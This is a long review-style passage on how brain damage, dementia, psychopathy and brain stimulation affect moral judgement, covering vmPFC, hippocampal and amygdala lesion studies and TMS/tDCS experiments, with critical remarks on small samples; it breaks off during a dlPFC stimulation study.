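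| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| **She believes it is sugar** | No harm: no significant difference between groups | Accident: no significant difference |
| **She believes it is poison** | Failed attempt: vmPFC patients much more lenient | Intentional harm: no significant difference |

All nine vmPFC patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents. The other two groups leaned the other way, though not reliably.

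The result adds usefully to the dilemma studies because the patients judged whether someone else's act was permissible. Neither the "Would you?" wording of the Iowa dilemmas nor the patients' possible frankness can explain why they would be lenient towards a stranger who tried to poison a friend. But five of the nine patients had also taken part in the 2007 study, so the two studies aren't independent.

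Young and colleagues think the patients fail to react emotionally to things they have to infer, such as what another person is thinking, but react fairly normally to things that happen. If so, an intention to poison someone would not upset them unless somebody was poisoned. The team didn't measure emotion during the task, so their explanation relies on earlier work with similar patients.

They also write that the patients' judgements "largely neglect harmful intent", which is too strong for their data. The patients rated failed attempts to harm as worse than harmless acts, and intentional harms as much worse than accidents. The outcome is the same within each comparison, so only the intention can account for the difference. It seems more accurate to say that a bad intention counts for less with these patients when no harm results.

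That also makes it unlikely that these patients simply can't tell what others intend. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, a 2018 study, patients with vmPFC damage detected others' intentions about as accurately as the comparison groups did, although earlier studies had given mixed results. Findings on accidents are less consistent. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* lists both accidental and attempted harms among the cases these patients judge abnormally, whereas Young's patients judged accidents the way everyone else did.

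### Spontaneous and deliberate judgements

People also react to wrongdoing without meaning to. *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* (Cameron, Reber and colleagues, 2018) studied these spontaneous reactions by asking people to judge whether an action was wrong while ignoring another action shown just before it. If the first action is murder, people tend to judge the second more harshly. A mathematical model then separately estimates how strongly the first action sways someone and how reliably that person judges the second.

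Patients with vmPFC damage scored lower on both. The first result fits the idea that their automatic reaction to wrongdoing is weaker. It is also evidence against explaining everything by poor self-control, because people who struggle to ignore distractions should be swayed more by them.

The second result is harder to reconcile with the claim that patients injured as adults keep their moral knowledge intact. They may know that theft is wrong and still be worse at applying that knowledge when a task is quick and distracting. Saver and Damasio's problems did not require EVR to work quickly or ignore distractions.

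### Damage in childhood

Adults like EVR had decades to learn moral rules before their injuries, but in 1999 the Iowa group described two young adults whose frontal damage occurred in infancy. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a frontal tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had normal basic mental abilities and came from stable homes, with siblings who behaved normally. But both stole, lied constantly, assaulted people and neglected their own children, and neither showed any remorse.

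Their moral reasoning also differed from that of patients injured as adults. When asked to think through moral dilemmas, they mostly considered how to avoid punishment, which the researchers regarded as typical of a ten-year-old. So early damage seems to interfere with learning the rules, while later damage interferes with using them. This evidence comes from only two people, and the second had damage on the right side alone, extending well beyond the vmPFC. In *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, Boes, Grafft and colleagues (2011) trace a 14-year-old boy's neurological and psychiatric problems to a left vmPFC that was malformed from birth.

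In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues published a larger study that used the dilemmas again. According to *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, a neurosurgeon's commentary (Ulu, 2014), the study compared eight people whose vmPFC was damaged by the age of 16 with nine who had early damage elsewhere in the brain. It also reused the 2007 answers of the six Iowa patients injured as adults and the twelve healthy people.

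The team separated out *self-serving* stories, in which breaking a moral rule benefits only the person who breaks it. Examples include lying on a CV and harming an annoying boss. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) gives the main results:

- People with early vmPFC damage accepted more self-serving acts than any other group. Those injured before the age of five accepted the most.
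- Patients injured as adults rarely accepted such acts, and neither did healthy people.
- Like the patients injured as adults, people with early damage also accepted more sacrifices in high-conflict dilemmas.
- In stories where a lesser wrong would help others, such as lying to save people from physical harm, those with early damage usually accepted the act and didn't differ from the other groups.

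The researchers infer from the last result that people with early damage appreciate other people's welfare but don't weigh it properly against their own interests. They suggest that children normally learn to feel bad about selfish acts through feedback, for example by grabbing a toy and seeing the other child cry, and that this learning depends on the vmPFC.

That is plausible, though approving of a lie that protects people is weak evidence of caring about them, since most people would approve and doing so requires no sacrifice. The age effect is also uncertain, because splitting eight patients by age leaves only a few in each group. The difference between early and adult injury is better supported, since the 1999 cases are consistent with it and the study included people with early damage elsewhere in the brain.

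### Working on someone else's behalf

None of these studies measured whether patients would give up anything for another person. Earlier experiments with economic games had found patients less generous, but giving in those games meant losing money, so the patients could have either stopped caring about others or started caring more about money.

In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) avoided this by having people exert physical effort for rewards. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handgrip at 30% to 70% of their maximum strength for two to ten credits, which were worth money. On half of the trials the money went to the participant, and on the other half it supposedly went to an anonymous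 stranger whose gloved hand they had seen waving from behind a door. The stranger was actually a researcher, but no participant reported doubting the story.

The vmPFC patients earned as much for themselves as the other groups did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. Their odds of choosing to work for the stranger were about a third of healthy people's. They were also more likely to fail after agreeing to help. They reached the required force on 95% of the trials they attempted for themselves and 87% of those for the stranger, while healthy people managed about 97% for both. Lockwood and colleagues call this "superficial prosociality".

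They also fitted a model in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value = reward − K × effort²

A larger K means that effort puts a person off more. To illustrate with invented values, if K is 0.2, an offer of ten credits at effort level 5 is worth 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 5, more than the one credit for resting. If K is 0.4, the offer is worth nothing, so the person rests. The vmPFC patients' K was about twice that of patients with damage elsewhere when a stranger stood to gain, but there was no difference between the groups when the patients themselves stood to gain.

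The vmPFC patients differed from one another, however. Damage to the inner surface of the vmPFC was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger and more willingness to work for oneself, while damage further to the side, on the underside of the frontal lobe, was associated with the opposite pattern. If this is right, two groups of vmPFC patients could behave quite differently depending on where their injuries lie, which may help explain why one earlier study found vmPFC patients more willing to cooperate with a group.

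A second study, *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* (Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), gives some reason to doubt the part of this finding about the side region. Its patients came from the same database of 453, so many of them probably took part in both studies. The 28 vmPFC patients, 21 patients with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people had to learn by trial and error which of two symbols won points 75% of the time rather than 25%. The points went to the participant, to a stranger or, in a control condition, to nobody.

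When playing for the stranger, the vmPFC patients picked the better symbol 57% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. They did better when playing for nobody, so they were able to learn this kind of task. The other groups did about as well for the stranger as for nobody.

The team described learning with a standard rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

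If someone thinks a symbol pays out half the time and it then pays out, a learning rate of 0.3 raises their estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, while a rate of 0.1 raises it only to 0.55. The vmPFC patients had lower learning rates after good outcomes for the stranger than after good outcomes for nobody, so they apparently learned less when another person benefited. This was clearest in patients with damage to the subgenual cingulate, the part of the brain's inner surface below the front of the corpus callosum.

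Both studies link damage on the inner surface to doing less for others. But damage to the side region was associated with greater helping in the 2024 study and with slower learning for the stranger, relative to oneself, in the 2025 study. The two tasks measure different things, so both results could be right. The injuries also tend to follow the areas supplied by particular arteries, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to one small region.

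The patients weren't simply more selfish, either. Healthy people learned better for themselves than for nobody, and the vmPFC patients didn't.

### Unable to empathise or unwilling to

A person might do little for a stranger because she can't tell what the stranger feels, or because she would rather not think about it. Other studies suggest that patients with vmPFC damage have trouble telling what others feel. Scheffer and colleagues cite evidence that they are worse at recognising emotions from faces and voices and show less bodily arousal at pictures of people in pain. In the 2018 study of suffering, participants overheard a partner talking about a personal tragedy before a game with money. Participants without vmPFC damage then gave that partner more, but the vmPFC patients did not.

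Scheffer and colleagues tested whether people with vmPFC damage are unwilling to empathise. In one task, 13 patients with vmPFC damage, 13 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards. Choosing one deck meant focusing on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph, and choosing the other meant describing the child's appearance. In a second task, they could report either another person's reaction to a picture or their own.

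| Group | Chose the refugee's feelings | Chose the other person's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC patients | 47% | 33% |
| Patients with damage elsewhere | 44% | 33% |
| Healthy people | 37% | 31% |

The team had predicted that the vmPFC patients would avoid empathy more than the others, but they didn't. This seems to suggest that people with such damage are less able to empathise, rather than less willing. However, the experiment didn't test how well these patients could empathise, and it could detect only large differences between groups. Seven of the 13 patients had damage on only one side of the brain, whereas the Iowa dilemma studies concentrated on people with damage on both sides.

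The result may be reconciled with the handgrip study, in which patients seemed less willing to help, because choosing a card that says "feel" takes little effort. Patients may be as ready as anyone to consider a stranger's feelings but not be moved enough to squeeze a handgrip for that stranger. This would also fit the questionnaire results from the learning study, in which vmPFC patients rated their own empathy about as highly as other people rated theirs. Scheffer and colleagues themselves warn that such patients have a reputation for talking "a good game" in the laboratory and behaving differently outside it.

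### Whether the patients are "more utilitarian"

Koenigs and colleagues described their patients' judgements as more utilitarian. The label is accurate if it means only that the patients accepted sacrifices, but it conflicts with the handgrip results if it describes their moral outlook, because utilitarians count a stranger's good as equal to their own. A consistent utilitarian would squeeze as hard for a stranger's ten credits as for her own, assuming the money would do both of them equal good. Healthy people don't meet that standard, and patients with vmPFC damage are further from it.

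A defender of the label could reply that it describes judgement, while these findings are about conduct. Nobody in the handgrip study had to say what they *ought* to do, so the patients could in principle hold impartial views and fail to act on them, much as EVR knew social rules that he didn't follow. This defence is weaker for people with early damage, who said yes to purely selfish acts, but the original claim was about patients injured as adults, who refuse such acts. The Iowa and British studies also tested different patients, so it isn't known whether the people who accept the most sacrifices are the ones who do least for a stranger.

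The leniency towards failed attempts doesn't help the defender, because it doesn't fit either of the usual versions of utilitarianism, even though "no harm done" sounds like something a utilitarian would say. Utilitarians who judge an act by its actual results can excuse the failed poisoner, but they must treat an accidental poisoning as just as wrong as a deliberate one with the same result, and the patients rated the deliberate one as much worse. Utilitarians who judge an act by the results the agent could expect would condemn the failed poisoner, whom the patients were unusually ready to excuse.

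## Damage outside the vmPFC, dementia and psychopathy

Results from the comparison patients in Iowa and Italy suggested that brain injury in general doesn't make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Two kinds of injury seem to make people less willing.

### The hippocampus

The hippocampus lies deep in each temporal lobe and is best known for its role in remembering events. People who lose it also find it hard to imagine scenes, though they can still reason about causes and about what other people think.

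McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested five men whose hippocampi had shrunk after limbic encephalitis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain. Compared with healthy men of similar age, the left hippocampus was about 17% smaller and the right about 12% smaller. The amygdala was normal in size, and a whole-brain search found no shrinkage elsewhere. The five patients and eleven healthy men read the 50 stories from the Iowa study, with almost the same wording, and answered the same "Would you…?" questions. The table gives the percentage of stories to which they said yes.

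| Kind of story | Hippocampal patients | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Low-conflict personal | 0% | 2.7% |
| High-conflict personal | 33.8% | 65.0% |

Only the last difference was significant, and it was large. On average, the patients accepted the proposed action in four or five of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas, and the healthy men in eight or nine.

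McCormick and colleagues also compared their patients with the six Iowa patients, who had accepted 70.5% of the same dilemmas, and called the two patterns strikingly opposite. That comparison is unreliable because healthy people's acceptance rates evidently vary a lot between samples. The Iowa odds ratio of 4.70 implies that healthy people there accepted roughly 34%, the same as the British patients, whereas the healthy British men accepted 65%, close to the Iowa patients. The only informative comparison is therefore between patients and controls in the same study, which for the hippocampus rests on five patients and eleven controls.

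After the task, the team asked everyone how they had decided. The healthy men tended to describe a first reaction of horror, followed by thoughts about the lives they would save, and they had pictured the high-conflict scenes in particular detail. The patients mostly said they had gone with a gut feeling, and they had pictured the high-conflict scenes no more vividly than the others. McCormick and colleagues infer that healthy people get past the horror by imagining a future in which several people are alive, and that people who can't imagine this are left with their first reaction.

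This explanation is attractive, but other evidence about imagery fits it poorly. In a 2012 study of healthy people, Elinor Amit and Greene linked visual imagery to deontological answers, apparently because people picture the victim more readily than the people who would be saved. McCormick and colleagues cite this study and grant that poorer imagery could in principle have made their patients more utilitarian.

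The skin conductance results also give only limited support to the idea that emotion overwhelmed the patients during high-conflict dilemmas. The patients were more aroused than the healthy men during these dilemmas, but also during every other kind of story, including the one about harvesting turnips, and the gap was not reliably wider for the dilemmas. Their relatives reported that they had become more easily overwhelmed since the illness. A generally anxious person might well prefer to do nothing in a horrible situation, regardless of what he can imagine.

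By contrast, Craver and Keven (2016) reported in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* that patients with hippocampal damage showed no bias towards deontological answers. McCormick and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. The damage in Craver and Keven's patients extended beyond the hippocampus, perhaps into the amygdala. Those patients were also asked what was morally acceptable rather than what they would do, and that question may have been less upsetting.

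Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021), in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*, tested the second suggestion. They asked amnesic patients with temporal lobe damage and controls about the same harmful acts in personal and abstract wording, and the wording made no difference to either group. The patients were less willing than the controls to accept the sacrifice, as McCormick's patients had been, and rated the acts as more emotionally intense. The exception was a patient whose damage reached the amygdala on both sides. So the first suggestion, about where the damage stopped, looks more promising.

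*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* recounts that, on another task, people with hippocampal damage changed their opinion of someone's character even more than healthy people did after learning that he had done wrong, whereas people with vmPFC damage hardly changed theirs.

### The basolateral amygdala

Shenhav and Greene found that amygdala activity tracked how bad a harmful act felt. Losing the amygdala should therefore make people more willing to push, and Verfaellie's exceptional patient fits that prediction. But damage to one part of the amygdala seems to make people less willing.

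Some people in the Namaqualand region of South Africa have Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The local mutation can leave calcium deposits in the *basolateral amygdala*, the part that resembles cortex, while sparing the *central-medial amygdala*. In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) compared five people who had this damage on both sides of the brain with eleven healthy people from the same area, matched for age, IQ, income and religion. A local assistant presented the Iowa stories in the participants' own dialect of Afrikaans.

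The groups gave similar answers to the non-moral stories. On dilemmas that involved a death, the patients said yes 61 percentage points less often than the healthy people (margin of error 15 points). Every healthy person would have turned the trolley towards the one person, and none of the patients would. In another story, testing a vaccine kills one person and saves millions. All but one of the healthy people accepted this, and none of the patients did.

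The study tested only five patients, but all five scored lower than all 11 healthy people on these dilemmas. If the damage made no difference, the probability of this happening would be 1 in 4,368. Bigger concerns than chance are that all five patients have had the same inherited disease all their lives and that nobody has repeated the study elsewhere.

Van Honk and colleagues explain the result with a distinction from research on learning. *Model-free* choice relies on a value that an act has acquired through past reward and punishment. *Model-based* choice works out what would happen and values that:

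value of an act = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

Suppose that each death counts as −1 and the outcomes are certain. Turning the trolley has a model-based value of −1 and leaving it alone a value of −5, so the person turns it. A model-free system already assigns killing someone a strongly negative value, regardless of how many people are on the other track. In rats, the basolateral amygdala supports choices based on outcomes and the central amygdala supports habitual ones. If the same is true of people, the patients have kept the stored aversion to killing but lost the ability to weigh lives against it.

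One exception fits this explanation. In a story about encouraging the use of a vaccine that will make a few unidentified people ill, more than half of the patients accepted doing this, much like the healthy people. Nobody attacks anyone in that story, so it contains little that would trigger a stored aversion.

Still, the team didn't measure model-based choice in these patients, and another explanation is possible. In interviews afterwards, the patients understood that turning the trolley would save five lives, but four of the five patients said they couldn't do it because it was too distressing. They might have given too little weight to the lives saved, or too much to their distress.

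The dual-process theory can easily explain why hippocampal patients refuse more often, as a failure of the controlled process. It is harder for the theory to explain why damage to part of the amygdala, which it treats as a source of emotional resistance, should make people refuse even to hit a switch. The theory needs at least two roles for the amygdala, one in recoiling from an act and another in caring about its results. Greene's suggestion that a currency-like emotion lies behind utilitarian answers would leave room for the second. Van Honk and colleagues also report that a minority of the amnesic patients in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* gave substantially more utilitarian answers, so the effect may depend heavily on which parts of the amygdala are injured.

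The South African patients' refusals don't show that they are kinder than other people. In an earlier experiment they invested twice as much money in strangers as healthy people did, and van Honk and colleagues speculated that the patients don't routinely distinguish themselves from others. But Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that basolateral amygdala damage makes generosity fall off faster as the recipient becomes more socially distant.

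### Frontotemporal dementia

Strokes and tumours in the relevant brain areas are rare, so researchers have also studied dementia. In *behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia*, parts of the frontal and temporal lobes waste away, and the first signs are usually changes in personality and social conduct. Alzheimer's disease usually begins with memory loss and affects the vmPFC later, so Alzheimer's patients are a useful comparison group that controls for the general effects of dementia.

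In 2005, a team led by Mario Mendez compared 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people on the trolley and footbridge dilemmas. All three groups knew ordinary moral rules and judged the impersonal trolley dilemma similarly, but the patients with frontotemporal dementia differed on the personal footbridge dilemma. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a 2014 paper on people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, counts this among the studies in which patients gave more utilitarian answers. The Iowa study had a similar result two years after Mendez's.

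Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 17 studies, 12 of them on the behavioural variant. They conclude that these patients consistently lean towards utilitarian answers. Their own table of results is more mixed:

- A 2017 study of about ten patients found them more willing than Alzheimer's patients and healthy people to do harm in a personal dilemma, but not in an impersonal one. They also showed less arousal.
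- Another 2017 study, of 13 patients, found more acceptance of harm in *low-conflict* personal dilemmas.
- In a 2011 study, 13 of 22 patients would push the man. Those who would were worse than the others at recognising what people feel, but had similar empathy, moral knowledge and reasoning ability.
- A 2021 study of 26 patients, among the largest, found that they made normal choices.

The second result differs from the Iowa group's finding that vmPFC patients refused every low-conflict act. Calling it utilitarian is also doubtful, because most low-conflict acts benefit only the person who does them, such as leaving an injured man by the road to protect the car's upholstery. Patients who accept these acts are more like people with early vmPFC damage, who approved of self-serving wrongs, than like people injured as adults.

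The abnormality in the 2021 study was in how the patients felt. After high-conflict choices, 61.5% reported feeling "extremely good" about their decision. It seems possible for the emotions surrounding a dilemma to change a great deal while the answers stay the same.

Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, looked more closely at such feelings by interviewing seven patients with mild dementia and seven healthy older people about seven dilemmas. Two dilemmas were about violating one person's rights for the sake of others, and the rest were about duties to family and giving up one's own interests. The patients mentioned joy ten times and guilt once, while the healthy people mentioned joy twice and guilt five times. When asked to explain their choices, the patients gave 30 thin or empty explanations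 and the healthy people gave three.

Six of the seven patients also changed the terms of a dilemma to escape the choice. One proposed splitting a medicine that would not work if split, and another said he would jump in front of the trolley himself. He gave a clearly deontological reason for refusing to push the man, that "it's wrong to do something bad to make something good happen".

Antoniou and colleagues conclude that these patients' utilitarian answers come from positive emotion and prosocial values such as kindness, not from emotional detachment. However, this sample showed no utilitarian shift. On a scale where lower scores are more utilitarian, the patients averaged 15.1 and the healthy people 15.7. The patients may also misjudge their own motives, since people with this dementia often lack insight into how they have changed, and these patients could say little about their reasons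 in the same interviews. The study does establish that a patient can give a utilitarian answer and describe it, sincerely as far as anyone can tell, as a way of helping people.

### Why dementia is a poor guide to location

Mendez's dementia patients and the Iowa patients both seem to support a role for the vmPFC, but the dementia evidence is much less specific. The disease damages the vmPFC, the rest of the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula (a fold of cortex involved in sensing the state of the body), the front of the temporal lobes, the amygdala, and the fibres that connect them. Any of these, or several together, could be responsible.

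Researchers try to narrow this down by measuring how much tissue each patient has lost in each region and correlating the loss with the answers. But regions that the disease attacks together also shrink together. Suppose that only the vmPFC affects answers, that its shrinkage has a correlation of 0.5 with them, and that its shrinkage has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the insula. The insula's shrinkage will then correlate with the answers at

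0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

even though the insula does nothing. To tell 0.45 from 0.50 reliably, researchers would need far more than the 13 patients in the 2017 study that tried this approach. That study linked utilitarian answers to the vmPFC and, through a measure of resting activity, to the insula.

The disease also keeps spreading, so two patients with the same diagnosis may have lost quite different amounts of tissue, and the surviving tissue may work badly. Doctors diagnose the behavioural variant partly from a loss of empathy and social propriety, so a finding that these patients have blunted emotions partly reflects how they were selected for the study.

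The most useful dementia study also included patients with focal injuries. In 2014, a team led by Sandra Baez compared 19 patients with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia to eight patients who had had strokes in the frontal lobe. Both groups were more lenient than healthy people towards failed attempts to harm, as Young's vmPFC patients were. But the dementia patients judged accidents more harshly than the stroke patients did. The leniency probably comes from the frontal damage that both groups had, and the harshness towards accidents from damage elsewhere in the brain.

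Patients with frontotemporal dementia can be compared with Alzheimer's patients, which is an advantage over the focal studies. Alzheimer's patients also have dementia but generally keep their aversion to direct harm, so general mental decline probably doesn't cause the shift. Their answers are slightly at odds with McCormick's result, since Alzheimer's damages the hippocampus early and should presumably make people refuse more often. But most healthy people already refuse to push the man on the footbridge, so the refusal rate has little room to rise.

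### Korsakoff's syndrome

Korsakoff's syndrome follows a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually in heavy drinkers, and causes profound memory loss. Oudman, van Stigt Thans and colleagues (2020), in *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff's syndrome*, expected patients to lean towards utilitarian answers. They gave 20 patients and 20 healthy people ten dilemmas from Kahane's work. The utilitarian answer was the intuitive one in five dilemmas, and the deontological answer was the intuitive one in the other five. The two groups answered both kinds similarly.

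The patients did justify their answers less maturely on everyday dilemmas and on those where the utilitarian answer was intuitive. The team scored the justifications with Lawrence Kohlberg's stages, in which the lowest level covers appeals to punishment and personal benefit, the next covers appeals to social rules, and the highest covers appeals to principles that may override the rules. As in the dementia interviews, people reached ordinary verdicts but gave unusual reasons for them.

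Patients with the syndrome also have severe amnesia, yet they weren't more deontological than healthy people, which makes it less likely that amnesia alone explains the hippocampal result. They also did worse on a test of mental control without giving fewer utilitarian answers, though ten dilemmas could easily miss a modest difference. Alcohol dependence without the syndrome may have a different effect. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found more utilitarian answers in 20 alcohol-dependent patients than in 20 healthy people. They used a different set of 50 dilemmas, so it's hard to say whether the two conditions differ.

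### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion, a lack of remorse and persistent antisocial behaviour. It involves no gross brain injury. But if people refuse to push because they would feel guilt and pity, psychopaths should be unusually willing to push.

Maaike Cima and two colleagues tested this in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups found impersonal harms more permissible than personal ones, and the psychopaths' judgements did not differ significantly from the others'. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand morality normally but have a problem with motivation.

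Koenigs, who had led the Iowa study, suspected that psychopathy was too broad a category. In a 2012 study of prisoners, he and his colleagues compared 12 psychopaths with low anxiety, whom some researchers regard as the core type, and 12 with high anxiety with 24 prisoners who weren't psychopaths. Only the low-anxiety psychopaths were more willing than the non-psychopaths to accept personal harms that would save others. Both groups of psychopaths accepted more *impersonal* acts, which the vmPFC patients had not done. Because Greene's impersonal stories include petty wrongs as well as trolley cases, this result could equally reflect tolerance of selfishness or concern for the number of people saved.

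In a 2018 meta-analysis of 23 studies, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that people who were more psychopathic answered moral dilemmas somewhat differently. The correlation was about 0.16, so under 3% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation) goes with psychopathy. Detecting a correlation that small takes around 300 people, so Cima's study, with 14 psychopaths, could easily have missed a real effect.

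A small effect is hard to reconcile with the view that losing guilt and pity is enough to produce the vmPFC pattern. Psychopaths might feel more than their reputation implies, or they might know which answers sound respectable and give those. They have also usually been this way since childhood, whereas the Iowa patients lost feelings they had relied on for decades. It's unclear which explanation is right.

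### The directions compared

The sample sizes below count only people with the condition. "Firmness" refers to the direction of the shift, because the size of the shift is uncertain in almost every case.

| Condition | Main regions affected | Answers to sacrificial dilemmas, compared with healthy people | Sample | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC injury in adulthood | vmPFC | More utilitarian | 21 across the three main studies | Fairly firm; similar results in Iowa and Italy |
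| Hippocampal damage | Hippocampus, sometimes with nearby tissue | Fewer utilitarian in two studies, no overall shift in a third | 5 in McCormick and colleagues; amnesic patients in two other studies | Tentative |
| Urbach-Wiethe disease | Basolateral amygdala | Far fewer utilitarian | 5 | Very large difference, but only one study |
| Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia | vmPFC, insula, temporal lobes, amygdala | More utilitarian in several studies, normal in others | 7 to 26 per study | Moderate |
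| Alzheimer's disease | Hippocampus and neighbouring cortex, then parietal areas | Little or no shift | 26 in Mendez's study | Moderate |
| Korsakoff's syndrome | Memory circuits | No shift | 20 | Tentative; one study with ten dilemmas |
| Alcohol dependence | No single region | More utilitarian | 20 | Tentative; one study |
| Psychopathy | No gross injury | Slightly more utilitarian | 23 studies pooled | Fairly firm that any effect is small |

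## Experiments that alter brain activity with stimulation and drugs

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of studying patients by changing healthy volunteers' brain activity for a few minutes or hours.

### Magnetic pulses, weak currents and pills

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a researcher holds a coil against the scalp and sends brief, strong pulses of current through it. Each pulse creates a magnetic field that passes through the skull and drives a small current in the cortex underneath, which makes neurons fire. A few pulses at the right moment can disrupt a patch of cortex for about half a second. Slow pulses, about one a second for 15 minutes or more, leave it less excitable for several minutes. *Mapping the Moral Brain*, published in Bioethics Today, calls this a temporary and reversible "virtual lesion".

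Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) is a gentler method in which a battery drives one or two milliamps between two damp sponge electrodes on the head, usually for about 20 minutes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it can change how readily they fire. Researchers usually assume that the positive electrode (the anode) excites the cortex beneath it and the negative electrode (the cathode) inhibits it.

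In a drug trial, volunteers swallow either an active drug or a placebo that looks the same, and in the best trials neither they nor the staff testing them know which. A pill affects the whole brain, so researchers learn little about which regions cause its effects, but it reaches deep structures such as the amygdala.

All three methods let researchers assign people to conditions at random, so the groups should differ only by chance. Many experiments also test each person both with and without the real treatment, which is rarely possible with a brain injury.

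### Disrupting the right TPJ

Koster-Hale's scans suggested that activity patterns in the right TPJ distinguish intended from accidental harm. In 2010, Liane Young, Rebecca Saxe and three co-authors had tested whether disrupting the region changes people's moral judgements. Volunteers rated stories like the one about the powder in a friend's coffee, on the same seven-point scale from forbidden to permissible. In one experiment, eight people received 25 minutes of magnetic stimulation before they read the stories. In the other, twelve people received a half-second burst as they made each judgement. The team also stimulated a nearby region for comparison, which MIT News' *Moral judgments can be altered ... by magnets* shows on a brain scan.

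In both experiments, disrupting the right TPJ made people rely less on what the character believed. The most striking change was that they judged failed attempts to harm more leniently. Young says in Live Science's *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation* that they also judged accidents more harshly.

Patients with vmPFC damage also judge failed attempts leniently. Both results would make sense if the TPJ helps people work out what someone intended and the vmPFC helps them react to it, though neither study tested whether the two regions have these separate roles.

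Experiments with eight or twelve volunteers can reliably detect only very large effects. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference within the same people, the true effect must be about 1.2 standard deviations with eight volunteers and about 0.9 with twelve. *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (Soutschek and Mattes, 2025) pooled the later evidence and estimated the average effect of TPJ stimulation on moral judgements at 0.35 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.14 to 0.57. If 0.35 is right, an experiment with twelve people would detect the effect only about one time in five. Young's team may have used an unusually effective procedure, but their two experiments probably overestimated the effect.

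The pooled figure shows that stimulating the TPJ affects moral judgement, but the effects differ between studies. In *Increasing the role of belief information in moral judgments*, Sellaro and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 60 people to excitatory, inhibitory or sham current. Excitatory current made people assign less blame for accidents, as expected if it strengthens the influence of beliefs, but it didn't change how they judged failed attempts. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested 36 people in *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, inhibiting the right TPJ while exciting the left one reduced blame for failed attempts, which agrees with Young's result.

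Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016), in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, suggest that the region contributes to moral judgement in more than one way, and that different experimental designs reveal different contributions. That may be true, but small samples could also produce inconsistent results. Soutschek and Mattes used each study's main outcome, so a study in which stimulation shifted judgements of accidents and one in which it shifted judgements of failed attempts both add to the average, even though neither replicates the other.

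### Disrupting or exciting the dlPFC

Stimulating the dlPFC can test the half of the dual-process theory that studies of vmPFC patients did not settle, which is that accepting a sacrifice like the one in the footbridge dilemma takes deliberate control. If the theory is right, disrupting the dlPFC should produce fewer utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas, and exciting it should produce more.

An earlier study of the ultimatum game gave Tassy, Oullier and colleagues a reason to doubt that the right dlPFC is a purely rational region. Disrupting it made people less likely to reject unfair offers, although they still considered the offers unfair, so the region seemed to help people act on their anger. In *Disrupting the right prefrontal cortex alters moral judgement* (2012), Tassy and colleagues gave 12 men 15 minutes of slow magnetic pulses over the right dlPFC and gave another 12 men sham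 pulses. For each of 15 moral dilemmas, the men then said whether the act would be acceptable and then whether they would do it.

| Probability of a utilitarian answer | Real stimulation | Sham | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Would it be acceptable to …?" | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.70 (p = 0.03) |
| "Would you do …?" | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 (p = 0.06) |

Disruption made people more willing to call the sacrifice acceptable, contrary to the theory, and perhaps less willing to say they would carry it out, as the theory predicts. In the sham group, people said they would do things they had just called unacceptable, and stimulation reversed this pattern.

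Tassy and colleagues then separately analysed the five dilemmas that had taken the sham group longest to answer. On these, stimulation reduced the number of people who said they would act (odds ratio 0.25, p = 0.03). But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main result, and it is based on five dilemmas and 24 people.

They also found that the sham group was less likely to call a sacrifice acceptable when other people had rated the dilemma as more emotional, and that this relationship disappeared after real stimulation. They infer that the right dlPFC helps bring emotion into judgements of acceptability.

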